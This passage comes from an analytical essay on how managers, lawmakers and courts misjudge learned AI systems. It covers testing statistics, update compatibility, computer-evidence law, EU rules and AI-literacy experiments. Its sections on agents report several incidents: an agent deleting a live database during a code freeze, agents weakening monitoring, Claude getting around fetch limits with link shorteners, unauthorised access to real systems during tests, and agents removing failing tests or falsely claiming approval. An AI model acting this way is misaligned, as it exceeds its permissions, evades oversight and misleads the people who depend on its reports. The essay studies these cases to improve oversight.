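These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the tester draws them at random from the requests the system will really get. Rewordings of one question are not independent, so 300 of them do not count as 300 trials.

Suppose a system never fails on routine requests, which make up 90% of the total, but fails on 20% of the others. Its overall failure rate is 2%, but tests that use only routine requests will never reveal a failure. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Prompts and sampling settings can also affect the results. Lin recommends varying them in tests and reporting which ones the tests and the finished product use.

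Failure rates for coding agents can differ substantially between groups of users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce used a language model to check real sessions for "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission. It found severe cases in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset and 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own staff.

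At Transluce, a rate that rounds to 0.0% means at most one case. A manager there could have concluded from thousands of sessions that the true rate was not much above 0.1%, and would have been badly wrong about the public sessions. The two sets of sessions differed in users and tasks, and probably in models, so we can't tell what caused the difference in rates.

A test can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

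Correct and incorrect descriptions of an evaluation's purpose shifted an agent's success rate substantially in opposite directions, but telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. A manager who explains the purpose of a test in the prompt may therefore get a result that doesn't carry over to ordinary work.

### Instructions and enforced permissions

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a declared code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to delete the data. Giving the agent an account that could read the database but not change it would have blocked the deletion, whatever the model wrote.

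A model usually follows an instruction in its prompt, but an agent that takes many steps can still be likely to break the instruction at least once. If an agent has 1,000 independent opportunities to break an instruction and follows it 99.9% of the time, the chance that it never breaks it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A manager who thinks of the instruction as a line of code would expect the agent to follow it every time.

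Kok Tin Gan, head of the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, similarly says in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that security is increasingly about what agents are authorized to do and which of their actions need approval.

Enforced limits can also fail if the AI has another way to do what they block. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unwanted action by the company's model Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around data restrictions. In some cases Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. A shortened link has a different address from the page it leads to, so a limit that checks only the requested address can miss the destination. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal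 real-world impact.

People can also be wrong about whether a limit exists. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment would have revealed this.

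Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that, after the later cases, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This enforced limit is much safer than an instruction. But it also makes the tests less realistic for any agent that will have web access after release, so managers may have to balance safety during testing against how informative the tests are.

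### When an agent reports on its own work

A manager used to ordinary software may also trust status messages too much. A conventional program normally prints "all tests passed" only after its code has checked the results, but a language model can generate the same words without any check having taken place.

In one session that Zhang describes, an agent had to update a set of software tests. It removed one that was failing, noted this in its reasoning, and then reported that it had converted the tests. The review found severe overselling of this kind in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. In other sessions, agents added code to a project's main version without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

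Managers can deal with both problems without changing the model. They can read the results directly from the testing software and set the code repository to reject changes that a second person has not approved. They can take both precautions without knowing why the agent misreported its work.

### Where instructions run out

In a case nobody anticipated, an ordinary program may stop with an error or apply a rule that doesn't fit. A language model will usually produce some response. Suppose a shop tells its chatbot to give refunds within 30 days, and a customer asks for one on day 31 after a month in hospital. A simple refund program would refuse. The chatbot might refuse, ask a member of staff or grant the refund, and the instruction doesn't determine which it will do.

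OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, explains that when instructions don't cover a case, models should draw on their understanding of what people intend and value, and should still accept human oversight. The new version has five main values, which ask models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, respect people's control over their own choices, and show care.

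OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases people did not foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again, and to raise the issue where appropriate. For example, it might point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but leave the decision to them.

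The same approach applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a division of authority in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the bounds set by both. In the refund case, a model that followed the Spec well would probably tell the customer about the refund limit and pass the request to someone who can authorize an exception. A shop that wants no exceptions should put the limit in the payment system.

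OpenAI uses its Model Spec as a target for training and testing its models. The Spec contains rules, some of which neither users nor developers can override, and the headline *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) could easily lead readers to think that the models run on written rules. But *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and explains that it is mainly for people to read. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models.

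OpenAI gives four reasons why its models don't fully match the Model Spec. Training may lag behind changes to the document. It can also accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and it can't cover every situation. Finally, a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A manager can therefore use the Spec to decide what to test, but still needs to test the model.

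The new examples may not help much with the hardest cases. Mowshowitz argues that in many of them, several considerations support the same answer, so they don't show what the model should do when those considerations conflict. The Spec also now prohibits models from getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. That should discourage tricks like the shortened links, but the Spec only describes intended behaviour, and a model may not always comply.

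### Checking a repair

Programmers usually confirm a repair by repeating the input that caused the fault. This works poorly when the same input can produce different outputs. If a prompt produces a bad answer 30% of the time, a single retry will succeed 70% of the time even if nobody has changed anything. If a fault affects 2% of requests, a tester needs about 150 trials in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen.

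The repair may also break something else. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for many other tasks, so Lin advises developers to treat it as substantive training and test whether things that worked before still do. Adding a sentence to the system prompt can also have side effects, because the model processes that sentence with every request. Either repair produces a new version of the system, which the 300 earlier clean trials did not test.

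Software engineers routinely rerun old tests after changing a program, because a change in one place can break another. Experience with software can therefore help managers repair AI systems, provided they don't assume that a fix affects only the fault it was meant to remove.

### More accurate updates that cause more errors

An update can make a system more accurate and its users less so. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what already worked:

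compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 90. If the new version gets only 72 of those 80 right, compatibility is 72/80, or 0.9. It has fixed 18 of the 20 old errors but introduced 8 new ones in cases where users had learned to trust the system.

A score of 0.9 is close to the worst possible here, even though it sounds good. The new version makes only ten errors, so if all of them were new, 70 of the original 80 correct answers would still be correct and the score would be 0.875.

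Suppose a user has learned exactly where the old version fails and checks only those 20 cases. If a check costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $50, the user spends $40 on checks and misses no errors. After the update, the same habit costs $440, because the user still pays for 20 checks and misses eight errors. Checking all 100 cases would cost $200. With a fully compatible update, the old habit would still cost $40, and less once the user learned which checks to drop.

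Real users don't know a system's error boundary this precisely, but Bansal and colleagues found the same effect in an experiment. Participants learned where an AI adviser failed before an update made it more accurate. For one group, the update only removed errors. For example, an adviser that had failed on all blue squares might now fail only on small ones. For another group, the update also introduced errors on objects the adviser had judged correctly. For a third, it improved accuracy without changing the error boundary.

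Updates improved the joint performance of the person and the AI unless they introduced new errors, in which case joint performance fell even though the AI itself was more accurate. It then stabilised again as people adjusted, so the drop may be temporary if users get feedback and the next update doesn't come too soon.

This is good evidence that people carry expectations over from one version to the next, but it isn't evidence that they think of AI as programmed rules. Anyone who has learned where an adviser is reliable could make the same mistake, however they think it works.

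Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during retraining. Bansal and colleagues simulated this for three high-stakes uses and found a trade-off between compatibility and performance. A manager choosing between two updates may therefore have good reason to prefer the slightly less accurate one, especially if users rarely find out that they have missed an error.

Applying the score to a language model takes care because its answers vary between runs. If the old version repeats only 95% of its right answers when run again, it will get about 76 of the original 80 right, even without an update. Running the old version twice gives a baseline for judging how many new errors the update caused.

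### What managers believe

The best-known evidence about managers comes from RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a 2024 report for which the American research institute interviewed 65 AI experts. According to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure*, the experts' explanations for failed projects included technical problems, misunderstandings about what AI can do, and a poor fit with agile development. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* adds that leaders' views of AI often rest on preconceived notions. The 80% figure is an estimate that RAND cites from earlier research, not a result of its interviews.

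The finding about agile development comes closest to supporting the idea that software habits mislead managers. Agile teams try to finish a usable piece of the product in each short work period. This suits a feature that programmers know how to build. A team training a model can plan two weeks of experiments, but it can't promise the accuracy the manager wants. But a manager may impose agile because the whole company uses it, without believing that anyone writes the model's behaviour by hand.

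The interviews are also weak evidence about leaders' beliefs because they record what data scientists and engineers said about their leaders' misunderstandings, and the interviewees may have had their own reasons to blame those leaders. Unrealistic hopes also fit several mental models. A leader who expects AI to solve a badly defined problem may be thinking of it as a clever employee rather than a program.

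Researchers who observe projects directly can rely less on engineers' memories. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes how Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues spent 2019 to 2023 with software developers at a multinational fashion company. Karunakaran traces the disappointing results of many in-house projects to early interactions between developers and other employees. This suggests that misunderstandings matter, but we can't tell from one company how common a particular belief is among managers.

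Managers may also test too little for reasons unrelated to how they think AI works. If each answer takes ten minutes to judge, 300 trials take 50 hours, and a manager with a deadline may run only ten, knowing that is too few. A team may get credit for launching on time, while the errors turn up later in another department. Vendors also influence what managers expect. OpenAI writes that it treats accidentally trained behaviour as "a serious bug", and a manager who adopts the word "bug" may expect the behaviour to be fixed the way software bugs usually are.

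An experiment could separate these explanations by asking managers how many error-free trials they want before releasing a system, telling some that it was written by hand and others that it was trained on data. Each trial and each failure would have to cost the same in both groups. If both groups asked for about the same number of trials, the rule-based mental model would not explain why managers test too little.

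The July incident at Anthropic suggests that a correct understanding of AI is not enough to prevent oversight errors. The company's researchers know that nobody wrote Claude's behaviour in advance, but a misunderstanding about an internet connection still left its models able to reach real systems.

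## Whether laws assume a programmed machine

Lawmakers often write requirements for AI systems they have never used or seen. If they think of these systems as written programs, they may, for example, demand the rule behind a decision, which a learned system doesn't have, and neglect the system's error rate, which is more useful. Such a mistake can last for decades and affect every organisation the law covers.

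A law fits the rule-based mental model if its requirements would work well on a written program and badly on a learned system. That fit doesn't show that its drafters thought of AI this way. Someone who understands machine learning may still want an agency's source code, for example to find out which data the agency uses.

### Publishing source code in New York

In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of the New York City Council, introduced a bill about the algorithms that city agencies use to target services, police the city or impose penalties. The civil liberties group NYCLU testified in favour of it. The bill would have required agencies to publish each algorithm's source code on their websites and to let the public submit data to the algorithm and see the results.

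The demand for source code fits the mental model of AI as programmed rules. Publishing the code would expose the rules in Graham's first spam filter, but not the word weights in his second. Those weights came from thousands of his private messages, and a reader would need the messages to explain them. An agency that trained a model on police or welfare records would have the same problem, because it could not publish the records.

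Source code can still reveal useful things about a learned system. If an agency sends an inspector to every building that scores above 0.9, somebody chose that number, and it is probably in the code. The code also shows which facts go into the score.

The bill's other requirement suits written programs, but public testing would work just as well on learned systems. A tenant could submit the same record twice, changing only the postcode, and see whether the score changed. For a learned system, this may reveal more than the code does. However, a few private tests can't establish how often the system is wrong, and people could also use them to learn how to evade a fraud detector.

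The council replaced both requirements before the bill became law in January 2018. According to the Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017), the final version required the mayor to create a task force to recommend how to share information about automated decisions with the public and what to do when those decisions harm people. The New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2018) expressly includes algorithms "derived from machine learning" in its definition of an automated decision system.

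So the council's drafters knew that some of these systems learn from data. But the definition doesn't show that this is why they gave up on source code. Agencies and their suppliers had security and commercial reasons to oppose its publication, however the algorithms worked.

The city later required agencies to report on their tools every year. Peter Koo, the council member who sponsored an early version of that law, called the tools "automated equations" in BetaNYC's *Council Member Peter Koo Introduces Bill to Require Reporting* (2019). The phrase sounds like the rule-based mental model, but it is a poor guide to what his bill assumed, because the bill explicitly covered artificial intelligence techniques. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To amend the administrative code*, passed as Local Law 35 of 2022, likewise defines an algorithmic tool as one derived from machine learning,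 predictive analytics or similar methods.

### Computers that English courts presume to work

In criminal trials in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was operating correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If the defence can show that the software may have malfunctioned, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it worked.

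Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 put the burden on the party using a computer-produced document. To have the document admitted, that party had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69.

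In January 2025, the ministry asked for views on the presumption because of the Post Office scandal. Courts had wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, based on false figures from the Horizon accounting system.

The best-known harm associated with the presumption involved Horizon. Horizon was conventional accounting software, so the rule-based mental model describes it correctly. The mistake was to expect a written program to be free of faults. This is closer to the expectation of perfect automation that Dzindolet and her colleagues proposed than to mistaking a learned system for a programmed one.

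Learned systems create a different problem, because they can be wrong while operating correctly. Accounting software that adds up a column wrongly has a fault, but a face recognition system that picks out the wrong person may not, because its developers expect it to make some mistakes.

Suppose the police compare a photograph with a database of 10,000 people, and the system wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000. It will return about ten innocent people. If the culprit is also in the database and the system always finds them, any one match has about a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit. These false matches occur without a malfunction, so a defendant who looks for one won't find it, and the prosecution could easily have shown under section 69 that the computer was operating properly.

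PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on probabilistic AI in criminal justice, made a similar point in its response to the ministry. It considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because police and courts increasingly use systems whose outputs are uncertain by design.

Two attempts to change the law in 2026 show how much the wording matters. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a record of House of Lords proceedings, describes both. Baroness Chakrabarti first proposed bringing back section 69, which would have shifted the burden of proof, but the question would still have been whether the computer worked. Her second proposal, in March, would have abolished the presumption. If someone reasonably challenged computer evidence, the court would have had to be "reasonably satisfied of the reliability of the evidence" before admitting it.

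The second version suits learned systems much better, because an error rate is relevant to reliability even when nothing has broken. It would also have let courts accept unchallenged evidence without further proof, saving them a good deal of work.

Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal on 10 March 2026. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had told the House that the minister seemed determined to deal with computer evidence through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, and complained that this would leave the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer. But the committee's June amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not change the hearsay rules in Part 20.

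Ministers have defended the presumption on practical grounds, which they could do even if they knew exactly how software fails. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records Baroness Kidron quoting ministers from two successive governments. One warned of unnecessary delays in every type of court proceeding. The other said that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a change could impede prosecutors.

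The ministry's proposed limits on reform also seem to reflect workload more than any view of how machines work. It wants the reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. It puts breathalyser readouts in the excluded group, even though a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor reading. The ministry says that courts handle many driving offences and that challenging the device in each case would be expensive.

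It is also unclear how much the presumption contributed to the Post Office convictions. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which no change to the presumption would have prevented. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that, as far as its author knows, nobody quoted the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. The presumption may still have affected which arguments lawyers thought worth making. According to Computer Weekly, the computing society BCS told the ministry's review that defendants had struggled to obtain system logs and error reports. Without those records, even a defendant who understood software perfectly would have had trouble proving a fault.

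France and Germany require more. According to Westminster Brief, the minister told Lord Arbuthnot that French courts require digital evidence to be reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output. Test protocols can work for learned systems if they measure error rates. Proof that nobody altered the output is less useful, because the system itself may have produced a false match.

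In the United States, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has proposed a new Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes three years of work on whether the existing rules ensure that AI evidence is reliable and authentic. The new rule would hold machine output to much the same standards as expert testimony, so a court would ask whether the system had enough data and a reliable method, and whether it had applied the method reliably. These questions make sense for learned systems. In its May 2026 report, however, the committee did not recommend adopting the rule yet and decided to revise and study it further.

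### The "logic involved" in a credit decision

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The word "logic" suggests steps that somebody wrote down and could hand over. The phrase "logic involved" already appeared in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, whose drafters can't have had today's AI in mind.

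In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered what the phrase requires. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Lawyersweek's *CJEU. C-203/22*, the explanation she receives must let her understand and challenge the decision.

The Court held that a company can't meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The company must instead explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in the words of the judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Earlier official guidelines had said only that companies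 did not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. The Court thus rejected an assumption that someone with a strictly rule-based mental model might make, that the full list of steps is the best explanation.

This is easy if the lender uses a simple scorecard. Suppose every applicant starts with 40 points, gets 5 more for each year at their current address and 10 for having a savings account, and needs 60 to be accepted. An applicant with two years at her address and no savings account gets 50 points. The lender can tell her that she would have been accepted if she had a savings account, and that having one adds 10 points to any applicant's score.

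In a learned system, the effect of a savings account may depend on everything else in the application. It might add 10 points for her but 2 for a neighbour who has lived on her street for ten years. No general rule about savings accounts would then be true, but the lender can still rerun her application with a savings account and report the new score. The Court similarly suggested that it may be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

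The ruling therefore fits learned systems better than the word "logic" suggests. But an explanation has to be both simple enough to understand and accurate about what the system did, and a company with a complicated model may meet only the first requirement, by giving a simple account that is roughly true. The applicant can't easily tell, and she may spend a year building up savings that turn out not to help. A lender trying to meet both requirements may choose a simpler model, which could be fairer to applicants or less accurate.

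A company also can't avoid the duty by having someone else make the final decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The duty depends on how a business uses the score, regardless of whether a programmer wrote the scoring rules or a program learned them.

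### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The definition of AI in the EU's AI Act of 2024 shows that the lawmakers behind it did not think all AI follows written rules. Article 3 defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to the Act's introductory recitals, this definition should not cover systems that automatically carry out rules defined only by people. It does cover some systems that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, so it does not exactly separate learned systems from hand-written ones.

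Laws that apply only to AI can miss serious harms from ordinary software, even if they distinguish the two correctly. An accounting program like Horizon would probably fall outside the definition of AI, though its errors helped send innocent people to prison.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

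Some of Article 14's requirements suit a machine that breaks down. A stop button is useful when an agent starts deleting files, but it doesn't help an overseer notice a wrong credit score that looks like all the others. Article 14 would work much better if overseers could tell which outputs are wrong, but the experiments on error boundaries suggest that they often can't.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, surveys 41 policies and argues that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them.

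A simple calculation shows how oversight can make things worse. Let e be the share of a system's decisions that are wrong, h the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and r the share of right decisions that the overseer wrongly changes. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × r

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. An overseer who corrects 30% of the errors fixes 15 of them. If the overseer also changes 2% of the 950 right decisions, that adds 19 new errors, for a total of 54. Despite careful effort, the overseer has left the public slightly worse off. If the overseer changes only 1% of the right decisions, the total falls to about 45.

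Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, with public review before they adopt the algorithm. In the example, an agency would have to measure h and r instead of assuming that having a person present is enough. This seems reasonable, though h is hard to measure when the right answer becomes known years later or never.

His critique applies whether an algorithm was programmed or trained. An overseer could miss errors in a hand-written benefits formula for the same reasons, including haste, habit and lack of information. If he is right, many oversight laws rest on a mistaken assumption about people's ability to supervise machines, and correcting lawmakers' picture of AI would not remove it. The AI Act mentions automation bias, so its drafters evidently knew about part of the problem, but knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily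 protect anyone from it.

### Medical algorithms that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale, and a manufacturer normally needs a new review to make a significant change afterwards. This is awkward for a machine-learning system, because retraining it on new scans may change its answers in ways that nobody can see by reading the code.

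In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

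Under this approach, the FDA approves in advance the tests that a new version has to pass. For example, a plan might let a company retrain software that looks for lung tumours if the new version still finds at least 95 of the 100 tumours in a test set.

A test like this can miss the problem that Bansal and colleagues found with updates. If the old version missed five small tumours near the heart and the new one misses five near the ribs, both find 95 out of 100. But a doctor who had learned to check near the heart would now check the wrong place. A plan should therefore also count the errors that only the new version makes.

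The plans also depend on manufacturers knowing roughly what they will change. That is realistic for software with one narrow task, but it would be much harder for a general chatbot, where one round of training can affect answers on thousands of subjects.

### What publishers tell authors

Lin searched the policies of three academic publishers, SAGE, the Association for Psychological Science (APS) and the American Psychological Association (APA), for misconceptions about AI, using the versions in force on 1 April 2026. Reading these policies is more direct than inferring a law's assumptions from its requirements, because publishers often explain their rules.

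| Publisher | Claim in the policy | Lin's objection |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE, APS | A model may reproduce large pieces of existing text | It encourages a lookup-table picture and neglects uncredited paraphrase and borrowed arguments |
| SAGE, APS | Some models know nothing after a certain date, so their picture is incomplete | Many products also search current sources |
| APA | The organisation running the AI will probably have access to what users enter | Products differ in what they store and reuse |
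| SAGE, APS | AI cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking | Performance depends on the task and should be tested |

Only the warning about copied text is closely related to the lookup belief. That warning is true, as Lin accepts, so the disagreement is about emphasis. Publishers have good reasons to emphasise copying, because software can detect it and copyright holders can sue over it.

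The emphasis could still lead an author to think that copied text is the main danger. That author might run a draft through a plagiarism checker, get a clean result and submit another scholar's argument in new words. But the policies also include instructions to check citations and disclose the use of AI, which are sensible whatever an author believes about how AI produces text. Lin objects mainly to the reasons publishers give.

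Lin can't establish what the drafters believed by selecting passages and interpreting their wording. A committee might write "reproduce" because its lawyers asked for it. It is also hard to tell whether better wording would change anything. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure, but AI-assisted writing was about as common in those journals as in the others. Authors rarely disclosed it, and a disclosure rule can fail simply because nobody enforces it.

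### Accountability whatever the machine is

Many legal requirements make sense without any theory of how AI works. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin also discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The result would have been the same if the chatbot had fetched a prewritten answer or an employee had made the mistake. Liability also gives the airline a reason to find out how often its chatbot is wrong.

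Records are useful for similar reasons. If an agency keeps each input, each output and the version of the system that produced it, an investigator can later look for patterns of error. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and developers to test those systems and report serious incidents. These duties would have helped the sub-postmasters as much as they might help someone misjudged by a learned system.

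Rules about results are also more robust than rules about technology. After *Mata v. Avianca*, some American courts ordered lawyers to disclose or certify their use of AI. Lin criticises orders that regulate "AI use" in general without addressing the risk of invented sources. A lawyer who discloses using ChatGPT may still cite a fake case. A lawyer ordered to obtain and read every cited decision would discover the fake, even if they thought ChatGPT was a search engine.

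This defence doesn't excuse every outdated requirement. A demand for reasons helps people only if the reasons are true, and a company can always invent a plausible reason for a learned system's decision. Making someone responsible helps only if they have the information and authority to prevent errors. Otherwise, as Green warns, the overseer may take the blame for a system that the agency should never have bought. Even lawmakers who care only about accountability need to know what reasons and information a learned system can provide.

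### Whether beliefs cause policy

The New York source code proposal and the English presumption are the best examples of laws that a rule-based mental model may have misdirected, but there is no direct evidence that the belief was the cause in either case. New York's original bill also required tests, and the version the council passed mentioned machine learning. The best-known harm that the English presumption may have caused involved a program that people had actually written.

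The evidence would be stronger if lawmakers were on record arguing from this belief, for example by rejecting error-rate tests on the grounds that a program that works once will always work. Most recorded arguments in these cases are about cost, delay, trade secrets and fairness. But lawmakers may not state all their reasons, and an assumption they all share may never come up in debate.

Laws could also shape what people believe about computers. A court that presumes computers are right gives lawyers and jurors a reason to think so, and a city that promises to publish source code may lead residents to expect the code to contain an explanation. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron told the Lords that, in an age of AI hallucinations and deepfakes, continuing to presume that information from computers is reliable would create distrust in the law.

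People can also argue from a mistaken picture of computers without believing it. In the same debate, Lord Beamish described an appeal over Capture, the accounting system that some post offices used before Horizon. He said Capture had relied on corrupted floppy disks and its program was wrong. He accused the Post Office, which was opposing the appeal, of still arguing that the computer could not be wrong. The Post Office had an interest in defending the convictions, whatever its managers believed about software.

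## Whether explaining how AI works improves oversight

If people oversee AI badly because they misunderstand it, teaching them how it works should help. Researchers have tried this with videos, texts, a workshop and a game. Most of these lessons left people knowing more, or at least feeling that they did, but the effects on how well people dealt with bad output were mixed.

These studies measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: what people know about a system after the lesson, how much they trust it, and how many of its errors they catch. The number of errors caught means little unless we also know how many right answers people reject. Even without a lesson, someone who rejects one answer in ten at random will catch about a tenth of the errors and lose about a tenth of the right answers.

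### Theories that people form on their own

People who use a system without being taught how it works still form theories about it. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) interviewed eight office workers over six weeks about a system that predicted when their managers could be interrupted, then compared the workers' theories with how the system worked. When evidence contradicted their theories, the workers often fitted it into what they already believed. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, but it may help explain why regular chatbot users in the Searchlight survey were no better than other people at saying how a chatbot produces its replies.

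In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) taught people the workings of a music recommender that they could adjust to their taste. Participants quickly built sound mental models of its reasoning, and the teaching made them more satisfied with its recommendations.

This result is encouraging, but satisfaction with a music recommender is poor evidence of better oversight. Listeners know at once whether they like a song, so they only need to learn how to get better recommendations. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug or a court case first has to notice when the answer is wrong.

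### More knowledge and more errors

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) expected structural knowledge, or knowledge of how a system works, to help people catch errors. They asked 48 people to write a cover letter for a customer service job using CoAuthor, an AI writing assistant. All the participants had reported little familiarity with such tools, so a lesson on CoAuthor had a good chance of shaping how they thought about it.

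Half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use CoAuthor. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how a language model generates the suggestions, how the program filters them, and how the writer's text affects them. Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write. Whenever they pressed the Tab key, CoAuthor offered up to five suggestions for continuing the text. The researchers had programmed it to put a grammar or spelling error into two of every five suggestions.

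People who had seen the explanation did better on questions about how CoAuthor works. But their letters had more errors per word, as counted by Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations. Assuming the error rates follow a bell curve, a random letter from the group that saw the explanation would have a higher rate than a random letter from the other group about 68% of the time.

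With only 24 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations. The researchers used a one-sided test, which tests for a difference in only one direction and so requires less evidence to reach statistical significance. This is hard to justify for a result that contradicts the prediction. But the result would also have been significant in an ordinary two-sided test, because the reported figures (t = 2.32 with 46 degrees of freedom) give a p-value of about 0.025.

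An earlier pilot with eight people had the opposite result. Among suggestions accepted by people who had seen the explanation, 11% contained errors, compared with 22% for the others. Rismani and colleagues used this difference to choose the size of the main study. A sample of eight provides very little evidence about the true effect, but the reversal in the main study is a reason to want a replication.

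The groups also differed in native language. Sixteen of the 24 people who saw only the instructions were native English speakers, compared with ten of the 24 who saw the explanation. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted. But Grammarly also counts writers' own mistakes, and people writing in a second language may make more of them.

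In a follow-up analysis, people who had seen the explanation accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Faulty suggestions also made up a larger share of the suggestions they accepted, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.084). The analysis was exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests, so it is only tentative evidence of where the extra errors came from. The two groups requested, accepted and edited suggestions at similar rates, and human raters judged their letters equally relevant, clear and appropriate in tone.

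According to Rismani and colleagues, all participants noticed that some suggestions contained errors, so the group with more errors can't have believed the assistant was flawless. The experiment is reasonable evidence that explaining a writing assistant doesn't greatly reduce errors of this kind, but weaker evidence that the explanation increased them.

### Rejecting good answers along with bad ones

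An explanation can also make people doubt everything a system produces. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) studied 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen read a text explaining that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next token, with examples of its errors and tips for using it. The other 17 read only a short introduction to ChatGPT.

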